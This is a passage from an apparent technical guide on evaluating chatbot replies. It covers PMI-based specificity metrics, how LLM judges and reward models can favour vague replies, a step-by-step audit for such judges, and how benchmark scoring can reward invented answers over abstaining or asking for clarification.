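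They found that this matched people's choices between replies better than earlier metrics, including scores from ChatGPT. The advantage over ChatGPT may not hold against current models. Their approach can show which messages a reply responds to, but a reply can depend heavily on the conversation without adding to it, as ELIZA's line about the boyfriend does.

### PMI with current language models

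Evaluators now use an LLM judge more often than they train a small relevance metric, but PMI is in use again in several forms. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) calculates it from probabilities that a language model states in words when asked, so an evaluator doesn't need access to the model's internal probabilities.

It is hard to put a number on one possibility without seeing others, so instead of asking a model for p(reply | context) directly, Woodrow and Piech show it several candidate replies and ask it to divide the probability between them. They include an "other" option for everything not on the list. Without it, two candidates with true probabilities of 2% and 1% would have to share the full 100%, and the first would appear to have a probability of 67%.

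The model estimates the general probability separately, using four example pairs and a sample of possible answers to show what the data are like. One test used word associations. When people see "shove", 94% respond with "push", which makes up only 0.05% of responses to all words, so the PMI is about 11 bits. The other tests used emotions and logical relations between sentences. The method gave the best estimates of conditional probability on all three datasets, and its PMI estimates correlated with the true values at up to 0.78.

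In two of the three datasets, the main source of error was the general probability. The same is probably true of chatbots. A judge may recognise that "Great question!" fits a message about bread without knowing how often the chatbot says it. An evaluator with a large sample of the chatbot's replies can count how often the phrase appears instead of relying on the judge.

These tests used words and short labels, which are much simpler than a chatbot's paragraphs. Woodrow and Piech also tried the method on written summaries of what a student understands about programming, measuring how well each summary predicted a program the student wrote later. Expert summaries reliably scored higher than generic ones. This was a single case study with no true PMI values to check against, but the idea suits advice well, because a summary that would fit any student does not help predict what a particular student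 will do.

Woodrow and Piech compare their method with GEM, a 2025 method by Xu and colleagues that does need a model's internal probabilities. GEM measures how much a reply raises the probability of a second reply written for the same task. An empty reply should not make the second one much easier to predict. But a vague reply may predict another vague reply well, so GEM depends on the second reply being informative.

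Researchers also use this subtraction while a model is writing. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of each next word with and without the most recent text, and favours words that the recent text makes more likely. Its stated aim is to reduce the bias towards common, generic words, and it cites Li and colleagues for the idea.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) averages PMI over many prompts and replies to describe how strongly a model's replies depend on its prompts. The average is useful for comparing models, but a high average doesn't mean the replies are good.

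*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) provides some evidence that people do not simply prefer the reply with more mutual information. It used two language models to estimate how much information each reply in a pair shared with its prompt. The preferred reply shared more for some prompts and less for others. The pairs came from work on safety, where the better reply to a dangerous request may be a standard refusal, so the pattern could be different for everyday questions, such as those about bread.

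### Scoring a current chatbot's replies

An evaluator can calculate PMI for a chatbot that doesn't expose its probabilities by scoring the text with any language model that does. The result then measures how unlikely the reply is under the scoring model. The method works best for comparing chatbots on the same prompts, with a scoring model unrelated to any of them, because a model may assign unusually high probabilities to replies from a closely related model.

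For each reply, the evaluator records its log probability under its own prompt, under a set of unrelated prompts and under a set of prompts on the same topic. The evaluator first needs to remove near-duplicates of the reply's own prompt from the same-topic set. If the evaluator averages the reply's probability over 50 prompts and one of them rewords the original, the reply can score at most about 5.6 bits higher under its own prompt than under the set, however specific it is.

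As with swaps, it helps to include stock phrases and repeated prompts, and to blank out shared words if the repeated prompts score highest. The evaluator can also add good replies with their words shuffled. These should fail a separate fluency check, which can use the reply's ordinary probability per word.

The scores also need checking against human ratings of the same kind of conversation, because a metric that works on film dialogue may fail on baking advice. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz likewise recommend collecting human ratings in the relevant domain before choosing a metric. A few hundred replies would be enough to reveal a reversed ranking like the −0.24 for fact-based chat. Raters need separate questions about whether a reply suits other messages and whether it says anything new, because a PMI score may match their answers to the first but not the second.

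## Testing whether an automatic judge favours vague replies

An evaluator can test whether an LLM judge or reward model favours vague replies by using a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one reply that differ, as far as possible, only in vagueness. The judge's past choices don't show this clearly, because a vague reply usually also differs from its rival in length, layout and accuracy, and the judge may have been responding to any of these.

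### Rewriting a reply and rewriting it back

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o make such pairs in three steps. It first answered a question. It then rewrote the answer as an overview that sounded comprehensive and touched on many aspects of the subject, without enough detail about any of them. Finally, it rewrote this vague version as a concrete one of about the same length, going deeper into the aspect most relevant to the question. The judge compared the vague and concrete versions and never saw the original answer.

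For the baker with the dense loaf, GPT-4o might turn the advice about a longer rise into the remark that bread texture depends on ingredients, fermentation and baking conditions. It might then make that remark concrete by writing "Fermentation is the most likely cause, because dough that hasn't risen long enough stays tight in the middle." The concrete version doesn't have to match the original advice.

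The second rewrite is necessary because a language model changes more than its instructions require. It may tidy the grammar, add a polite opening or replace plain words with ones it uses more often. A judge comparing the vague version with the original could be reacting to these changes. If both versions have been rewritten, both should contain similar changes. The procedure comes from *RATE* (2024), which reports significant differences between results from single and double rewrites for features such as length, complexity and sentiment.

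Even so, the two versions may differ in more than vagueness. The researchers told GPT-4o to change nothing else when they asked for longer or more structured answers, but not when they asked for vaguer ones. In one published pair, about how researchers have studied clarification questions, the concrete version is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled points such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". In a separate test, models chose the more structured version of a reply 89.5% of the time, so structure could explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

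### Skew and miscalibration

The researchers summarised each judge's choices with two rates. For a reward model, let Δ*s*ᵢ be the score of the vague version in pair *i* minus the score of the concrete version. The skew rate is the share of the *N* pairs in which the vague version scores higher:

skew = (1/*N*) Σ [Δ*s*ᵢ > 0],

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. For an LLM judge, the bracket is 1 if the judge picks the vague version. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the judge disagrees with most people:

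miscalibration = (1/*N*) Σ | [Δ*s*ᵢ > 0] − *h*ᵢ |,

where *h*ᵢ is 1 if most people preferred the vague version and 0 if they didn't.

In this invented example with ten pairs, V marks a choice of the vague version and C a choice of the concrete one.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | V | C | C | C | C | C | V | C | C | C | 20% | – |
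| Judge A | V | V | V | V | V | V | C | C | C | C | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | C | V | V | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | 20% | 40% |

Judge A chooses the vague version three times as often as people do and disagrees with them on pairs 2 to 7. Judge B chooses it exactly as often as people do, but in different pairs, so it disagrees with people 40% of the time. A judge that always chose the concrete version would have a skew of zero and a miscalibration of 20%.

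An ideal judge would have zero miscalibration and the same skew as people, because people sometimes have good reasons to prefer the vaguer version. A judge that chose at random would have a miscalibration of about 50%, whatever people preferred.

### How reward models and LLM judges did

To test for a preference for vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions about research on language technology. People had written 78 of them for a collection called KIWI, and the researchers generated the other 22 on similar subjects. They chose scientific questions because these call for detailed answers, so a preference for vague answers would clearly be a fault.

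They tested four reward models of different sizes, all built using the same preference dataset, Skywork. They also tested three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. They asked these judges which reply was better, or whether the two tied, and gave them no criteria.

On average, the reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Their miscalibration was above 50%, so they agreed with people no more often than they would by chance. The LLM judges also chose vague replies more often than people did, and they differed from people most on vagueness and length.

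The human votes on vagueness warrant some caution because three of the study's authors cast them. Crowdworkers voted on the pairs for the other four features (length, structure, jargon and excessive agreement with the user), but the vagueness questions required specialist knowledge. The authors could spot missing substance better than most people, but they also knew what the study was about and regarded vagueness as a fault.

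Their votes were often split, too. The researchers report 85.7% agreement on 98 pairs, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. This works out to 56 unanimous votes and 42 split ones, where a single changed vote could have reversed the human verdict. Three people voting at random would average 75% on the same measure. Agreement was still higher for vagueness than for any of the other features.

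Ordinary users might like the vague versions more than the authors did, which would make the judges look better calibrated. But an evaluator who wants to reward useful answers has more reason to compare a judge with people who can tell what an answer leaves out.

The study also measured how strongly each feature correlated with preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the average correlation over the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People therefore tended to slightly disfavour replies with more of these features, while the reward model tended to favour them. The averages don't show how strong the link was for vagueness alone.

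### Why training might favour vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to prove wrong. If so, a reward model trained on the annotators' choices could give vague replies higher scores even if no annotator liked them.

The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but they looked for signs of the preferences in 2,500 examples from the Skywork data. When only one of two replies had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could easily learn these preferences from its training data.

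In the rewritten pairs, people chose the vague version much less often than the reward models did. The link between vagueness and people's choices was about the same in the training data, so the models probably weren't just copying annotators who liked vagueness. They may have learned to reward features that often accompany it, such as list formatting and a wide range of points. To test the falsifiability explanation, researchers could have people annotate the same pairs with and without a way to check the claims, train a reward model on each set of choices, and compare the models' skew towards vague replies.

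### Adding training pairs in which the vague reply loses

In the same study, the researchers tried to repair the reward models with extra training pairs. GPT-4o labelled the replies in the Skywork data as vague or not. Where neither reply in a pair was vague, it rewrote the rejected one to be vaguer. Each new pair marked the originally chosen reply as better than the vague rewrite. The researchers made 1,000 such pairs and trained each reward model further on them.

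Miscalibration on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 36. The skew towards vague replies fell by about 30 points, to roughly 31%. The reward models' average scores hardly changed on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. When the researchers trained the models against vagueness, jargon and length together, with 500 pairs for each, skew fell to 38.5% and miscalibration fell by 17.9 points. The RewardBench average dropped by about 0.9%.

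The improvement may be smaller on vague replies that GPT-4o didn't write. GPT-4o wrote the vague replies in both the training and test pairs from the same instruction, so a reward model could have learned to recognise the style of GPT-4o's overviews. The model could also have learned to penalise signs of rewriting, because GPT-4o had rewritten only the losing reply in each training pair. That would help less in the test, where GPT-4o had processed both versions.

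The vague reply also lost in every added pair. The models had no examples in which a general answer was better, so they may have begun to rate such answers too low.

The study covers only single questions in English, and the researchers acknowledge that synthetic rewrites may not include every way people and chatbots are vague. For example, a chatbot that gives a general answer and then asks a useful question could be more helpful over a whole conversation than it seems from its first reply.

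### The part of a reward that ignores the prompt

A reward model may also favour some replies regardless of the user's question. An evaluator can check for this by applying a form of context swap to the judge instead of the chatbot. The reward model scores two replies under their own prompt, then scores them again under other prompts, and the evaluator checks whether the difference between the scores changes.

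Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested a reward model that performed well on common benchmarks by replacing the prompts with random ones from the same data. The score differences between replies stayed centred on their original values. They argue that ordinary training allows this because each pair of replies usually appears under only one prompt, so the model can learn which reply won without learning how the prompt affected the result.

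They split the reward into two parts:

reward(prompt, reply) = prompt-related part + prompt-free part.

The prompt-free part of a reply's score is the same whatever the user asked. For a pair of replies, the method looks for the prompt-free difference *d* that satisfies

average over prompts of 1 / (1 + e^−(difference in reward − *d*)) = ½.

Once *d* is subtracted, the model should favour neither reply on average across prompts. Prompts that were likely to have produced both replies count more in this average. The left-hand side falls steadily as *d* rises, so a computer can find the right value of *d* by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie.

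Suppose a reward model scores the remark about bread texture higher than the advice about a longer rise, by 3 points under the baker's message and by 2 points and 1 point under two other sourdough questions. If the three prompts have equal weight, *d* is 2, so two points of the remark's 3-point lead do not depend on the baker's message and one point does. If the differences were 3, 0 and −3 instead, *d* would be zero and the whole lead would depend on the baker's message.

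A large prompt-free difference is sometimes reasonable, because clear writing is better than garbled writing under almost any prompt. But if the reward model consistently prefers overviews to concrete answers across prompts that call for different things, it is probably rewarding a writing style.

Mao and colleagues use the split to choose which examples the reward model learns from first. In each round, the model trains on pairs where the prompt-free part gives the chosen reply little or no advantage, and the others are saved for later. When the prompt-free part strongly favours the chosen reply, the model may already rank the pair correctly for the wrong reason, and training on it could increase the model's reliance on that part.

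In one experiment, the researchers took ordinary preference data and added examples with the same replies but an extra sentence in the prompt. The sentence asked for the shortest or longest possible response, whichever made the originally rejected reply the winner. To a model that ignores prompts, the added examples contradict the originals. With ordinary training on this data, the reward model averaged 46.4 on RewardBench, compared with 51.6 for the new method and 52.0 for a model trained without the added examples. In a larger test with models built on Llama 3, the new method raised RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82%.

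The calculation assumes that the reward is the sum of its two parts, which may not be true of every reward model, so the researchers don't use the prompt-related part as a score on its own.

### Training with replies borrowed from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tackle the same problem by adding training pairs that contain replies to other prompts. With the baker's message as the prompt, the training data might include these pairs:

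| First reply | Second reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about a longer rise | Remark about bread texture | Whichever the annotators chose |
| Remark about bread texture | Advice about knee pain | The remark about bread texture wins |
| Advice about knee pain | Advice about tax | Tie |

The advice about knee pain wins under its own prompt, loses to a reply about bread under the baker's prompt, and ties with the advice about tax. The reward model therefore can't predict the label from how the advice is written alone. The researchers could make 14 extra pairs from each original pair. They sampled half of these extra pairs and kept the ones their existing reward model judged badly, increasing the training data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

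Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the harder chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning questions.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the method removes a cue unrelated to the prompt by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen replies in the training data. They then added the same phrase to some of a chatbot's candidate replies and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained with borrowed replies was less likely than the ordinary one to choose a reply with the phrase. It might also be less likely to favour replies with an opening such as "Great question!".

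In the second row of the table, the remark about bread texture wins just because it is about bread, so this training may do little against low-information replies. Harder pairs could help, as with automatic metrics trained on random replies. For example, a pair could include a reply to another sourdough question, provided it doesn't answer the baker's question equally well.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reconstruct a prompt's meaning from a reply, an idea related to the reverse form of PMI. The smaller the error, the more closely the reply seems to follow the prompt. At its best, this measure scored the original reply better than a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time. But it was near chance at identifying which of two replies people preferred, so it couldn't replace a judge.

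Training reward models with the measure raised their accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. However, the measure can score safe refusals of harmful requests as off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switched it off for pairs where it conflicted too strongly with people's choice. Like reverse PMI, it would probably miss the remark about bread texture.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes another training method, which divides the reward model's internal representation of a conversation into factors that the score may use and factors that it should ignore, such as length or flattery. These training methods target cues such as length and stock phrases, and their results don't show how the reward models would score replies that are on topic but vague. An evaluator could find out by testing the models on counterfactual pairs.

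### Asking a judge directly about specificity

When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked LLM judges which reply was better, each judge had to decide how much specificity should count. Asking about specificity separately removes that decision. There is some evidence that LLM judges can recognise a poor fit when the question draws attention to it.

The table shows how often five judges were right on questions written with a particular user in mind. It comes from the matching test by Tao and colleagues, in which the wrong reply in the easy pairs was too general or didn't suit the user, while the two replies in the hard pairs were closer.

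| Judge | Type | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 90.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 88.8% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 85.2% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 74.7% | 67.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 54.2% | 55.7% |

The first two reward models in the table were about as good as the LLM judges on the hard pairs but worse on the easy ones. This could be because they had particular trouble rejecting replies that were too general, although mismatched replies could also explain it. ArmoRM performed close to chance on both kinds of pair.

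GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both did well on the easy pairs, yet they were among the judges that chose vague replies too often when asked only which was better. They may be able to recognise a general reply without counting it as a fault. The two studies used different questions and replies, so this is a guess until someone tests the same judge on the same pairs with both sets of instructions. Most reward models can't be tested this way because they simply return a score.

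### The same question in other words

A direct question about specificity is only useful if the judge would give the same answer when the question is reworded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this with five language models as judges. They took established instructions for several kinds of evaluation, including a yes-or-no question about whether a chatbot's reply was specific, and made four rewordings of each. They measured agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

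When the instructions were reworded, the judges' consistency on the question about specificity averaged a kappa of 0.39. GPT-4o was the most consistent at 0.55 and Llama 3.3 the least at 0.23. Random variation explains little of this inconsistency, because kappa was 0.89 across the tasks when the judges received identical instructions five times. People who worked from the reworded instructions reached 0.80. The judges' kappa was also 0.39 for a question about whether replies were interesting, and 0.26 for one about overall quality.

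Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in meaning, since people who compared the rewordings gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for how closely they asked for the same task.

A low kappa can also occur when most of the individual answers agree. On yes-or-no questions in general, the original wording gave the same answer as most of the five versions 94.7% of the time. Suppose a judge calls 90 of 100 replies specific under each of two wordings, and gives the same answer both times for 88 replies. We would expect agreement on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.33. The judge calls ten replies generic under each wording, but only four of them are the same. The chatbot's specificity score is 90% either way, but the judge is unreliable at identifying the generic replies, which are the ones an evaluator wants to find.

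Rewording can also affect rankings. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by how correctly they answered factual questions, changing the wording altered 43.3% of rank positions. In three tests on conversations, it altered between 0% and 10%. They didn't report a separate ranking for specificity.

They recommend asking the question in several wordings and using the majority answer. In one set of conversations, the majority answer had a correlation of 0.62 with human scores, compared with 0.55 for the average of all five answers. But when they used the average for replies that had no majority answer, the correlation was 0.51, so much of the gain may come from leaving out the harder cases.

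Asking the judge a yes-or-no question in an odd number of wordings always gives a majority answer, so no reply has to be left out because of a tie. The majority still can't correct a mistake that the judge makes under every wording. For example, a judge that called every reply specific would be consistent, but it couldn't distinguish vague replies from specific ones.

Most of the judges in this study are also older than the best models of late 2026. The researchers compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1 on a small sample, but they report how much the two models agreed, which doesn't show how sensitive GPT-5.1 is to rewording.

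### Judges that reward detail too much

A judge may also wrongly favour specific replies. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists "concreteness bias", a preference for replies with specific details such as numbers and complex terms. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a "specificity bias" towards detailed information even when more general information would be more relevant or apply more widely.

The same judge could favour both vague replies and needlessly specific ones. It might prefer a broad overview to a detailed discussion of one point because the overview covers more ground, and also prefer an overview full of unnecessary figures to one without them. In both cases, it would be rewarding a feature that good answers often have without checking whether the answer is good. Training a judge to reward detail could therefore correct its preference for vague replies but make it more likely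 to reward invented details, such as made-up temperatures.

The direction of a bias can also vary between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared replies with and without added filler. Three models favoured the longer version (+0.24 to +0.44), Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). These scores are for length, but they are a good reason to test each judge before using it instead of relying on results for another.

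### Auditing a judge

An evaluator can check a judge for both faults with a few hundred pairs of replies:

1. **Choose the prompts.** Take at least 200 from the kind of conversation that the judge will assess. Results on research questions may not apply to baking advice.

2. **Make the pairs.** Have a language model answer each prompt, rewrite the answer to be vaguer, and then make the vague version concrete again. Tell it to keep the length, layout and tone the same. Include some vague replies written by people or by another model, so that the result doesn't depend on one rewriter's style.

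3. **Check the pairs.** Someone who knows the subject should look for invented facts in the concrete versions, since a judge that rejects a false detail is doing its job. Remove pairs in which one version has become a list and the other hasn't.

4. **Collect human choices.** Ask at least three people who can judge the answers and don't know the purpose of the test. Show the versions in random order, allow ties, and keep the individual votes.

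5. **Run the judge.** Use the exact instructions planned for the real evaluation. Show an LLM judge each pair in both orders, because it may favour whichever reply comes first. Count a reversed choice as a tie, and report ties separately.

6. **Compare the choices.** Calculate the judge's skew, people's skew and the miscalibration rate for the pairs without ties. Also count the pairs in which only the judge chose the vague version and those in which only people did. With 100 pairs, counts of 45 and 10 give a miscalibration of 55% and are strong evidence that the judge favours vagueness. Counts of 30 and 25 give the same miscalibration, but they suggest a judge that is unreliable in both directions.

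7. **Test for the opposite fault.** Add irrelevant figures or technical terms to one version of a reply, or replace a correct number with a wrong one. A judge that prefers these versions is rewarding the appearance of detail.

8. **Change the prompt.** Score the same pairs under other prompts, including some on the same topic. If a reward model's preference for the vague version hardly changes when the user asks for something quite different, it probably depends on the style of the reply.

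9. **Ask about specificity separately.** Put the question to an LLM judge in three or five wordings and compare its answers with those of human raters. Look closely at the replies it calls generic, since a high overall rate of agreement can hide mistakes about these.

With 200 pairs, a skew near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and with 400 pairs, it is about five. The evaluator should repeat the audit after changing the judge's model or instructions. If the evaluator uses some of the pairs to adjust the judge, the final test should use new pairs, preferably with vague replies from a different source.

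## Deciding when a general answer is the better answer

An evaluator who penalises every general reply will penalise some good ones. People often write general replies themselves, and participants in See and colleagues' experiment most enjoyed a chatbot with a middling level of specificity. A specific reply can also be false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast two answers to a question about a date, "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". If a system has learned only the season, the second answer is better. They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

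A reply is *warranted* if it is as definite as the user needs and the available information supports, but no more so. In Grice's terms, it has to satisfy the maxims of both Quantity and Quality.

### Four cases in which a general reply is right

Each row of this table shows a good general reply and a vague one that resembles it.

| Case | User's message | Good general reply | Vague reply that resembles it |
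|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting or acknowledgement | "Thanks, the loaf came out perfectly!" | "Great, enjoy it!" | "Great, enjoy it!" in answer to "Thanks, but it's still dense" |
| Real uncertainty | "Exactly how long will my dough take to rise tomorrow?" | "I can't give an exact time, because starters vary from day to day. Mark the bowl and bake when the dough has grown by about half." | "Rising times can vary for many reasons." |
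| Missing detail | "How much salt should I add?" | "How much flour are you using? About 2% of its weight is usual." | "It depends on your recipe and your taste." |
| Advice that holds for everyone | "Can I taste the raw dough?" | "No. Raw flour can carry harmful bacteria, so wait until it's baked." | "It's always best to be careful with food." |

In the first row, the good and bad replies are both "Great, enjoy it!" That reply would do badly in a context swap because it suits almost any good news about food, but a more specific one would hardly help the happy baker. The other baker has reported that the bread is still dense, and the reply doesn't address that problem. Kalai and colleagues include "Greetings. How can I help?" among their examples of valid output, and a rater also has to see the user's message to know whether that greeting is enough.

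Neither reply about rising time gives a time, but the good one explains why and tells the baker what to look for instead. The good reply about salt doesn't give a final amount either. It asks for the one figure needed to determine it and gives a rule the baker can use immediately.

The advice about raw dough is general only in that it applies to everyone. It contains a definite claim that could be wrong, so it is not a low-information reply. The advice should stay the same if an evaluator swaps one user's profile for another's.

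### A test for raters

Two questions separate most of the good general replies from the vague ones:

1. Did the system have the information that a definite answer needs, or could it have asked for it?
2. Does the reply say what is unknown and what would settle it?

Raters should first write down what information a definite answer would require, then identify who has it. If the conversation or ordinary expert knowledge supplies it, the reply should be definite. If only the user has it, the system should ask for it, or state an assumption and answer on that basis. If nobody has it, the system should say so. Raters can skip both steps when the user only wants a greeting or an acknowledgement.

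A rater can't see whether a system could have given a more definite answer, but an evaluator can test for it. If another system gives a correct, definite answer to the same prompt, the information was available. The evaluator can also ask the original system again and tell it to guess. If most of the guesses are right, the system could have given definite answers in the first place.

The second question distinguishes a plain "I don't know" from a vague reply that hides the same ignorance. A baker who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but one who reads "Rising times can vary for many reasons" can't tell whether the system has a more specific answer. Saying "I don't know" can still be unwarranted, for example when the question is what colour grass is.

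*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) turns this distinction into a five-point scale for medical replies. False certainty scores 1. A generic hedge, such as telling the user to consult a doctor, scores 2. Naming the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray, scores 3. To score 5, a reply must also separate what is established from what is only probable or possible and, where relevant, propose a step that would reduce the uncertainty or explain why nothing can. The researchers have not yet tested whether raters using the scale agree, but its descriptions are concrete enough to adapt.

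Hedging doesn't justify the claims in the rest of a reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026). ChatGPT said the meaning depends on context, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude and DeepSeek invented other meanings. A better reply would have been "I don't know. Where did you see it?"

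### Scoring that rewards invented detail

Kalai and colleagues blame part of this behaviour on scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess can only help. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which an LLM judge scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. But its suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so a model could still score lower for admitting it doesn't know than for making something up.

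These benchmarks therefore make the opposite mistake from a judge who approves vague replies. "Sometime in autumn" gets no credit when graded against an answer key, though a judge without a key may accept it.

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs *L* and "I don't know" earns 0, then answering raises the expected score only if the probability *p* of being right satisfies

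*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, a system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a system can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard factual questions. The table gives the results without a stated penalty and the scores per 100 questions calculated from them. The last row shows a hypothetical program that never answers.

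| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, errors free | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting more than about a twelfth of a point for each wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead, but with a penalty of 1, the program that never answers beats both. On hard questions, an error penalty can reward saying nothing useful, just as a test of sensibleness alone does, so the share of correct answers needs to appear beside the net score.

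GPT-5-mini was mostly right not to answer. When told that only correct answers counted and that it should guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 points. Roughly nine in ten of the additional answers were therefore wrong. This figure is approximate because some of its other answers may also have changed between runs.

Developers who look only at accuracy may also reject changes that prevent many false answers. In another experiment, four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and gave no answer if the two disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, its score rose from 43 to 52. The other three models showed the same pattern.

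Some current rankings subtract points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its score ranges from −100 to 100 and counts correct answers minus wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) had found that leading models scored only slightly above zero. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the scores show.

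The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, was not the leader. It answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of questions wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or none to the rest. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but a program that never answered would have a rate of 0%, so this rate also means little without accuracy.

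### Credit for asking

A system can most easily avoid inventing an answer when the user has the missing detail and the system can ask for it. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how often systems ask by removing a key detail from each of 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for the detail or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Only 5.7% of their answers to the incomplete questions mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

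Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge to warn the reader. Wrong answers were hedged at about the same rate whether the question was incomplete (27.3%) or complete (22.3%).

The study also shows how easily raters can penalise the right behaviour, since both raters marked many requests for the missing detail as incorrect answers. When the researchers reviewed the labels, they moved 247 replies to a separate category for clarification requests and refusals. Of these, 238 were replies to incomplete questions. Measuring agreement between the raters could not have exposed the problem, because both had marked all 19 such replies in their shared sample as incorrect. Sadi and colleagues recommend scoring clarification as its own outcome.

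Older models asked for clarification even less often. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Most of the models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60–80%, when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but they requested clarification at most about 5% of the time when simply asked to answer. Sadi and colleagues found a much higher rate, but the gap left by "this chief" is more obvious, so comparing the two rates doesn't show whether newer models have improved.

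Benchmarks now give credit for declining to answer or asking for clarification. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets containing questions that lack a needed detail, rest on a false premise, have no known answer or otherwise can't be answered as written. They found that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a system can't score well by declining everything. In the version that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes, 3,678 of 8,220 prompts are unanswerable, so a program that always declined would be right on 44.7% of them.

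OpenAI's HealthBench covers longer, more realistic conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. A language model checks each reply against the criteria for that conversation. Its seven themes include hedging, seeking context and recognising emergencies, so a reply can earn points for asking about a symptom or admitting that the evidence is unclear. The survey reports that models' worst replies scored about a third below their usual level and that models were still unreliable at asking for context.

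Later results are sparse. The *HealthBench* page on the tracker LLMReference lists only three models, with length-adjusted scores between 55.8 and 57.0. It attributes the highest to OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. These scores combine all the themes, so they don't show how well a model hedges or asks questions.

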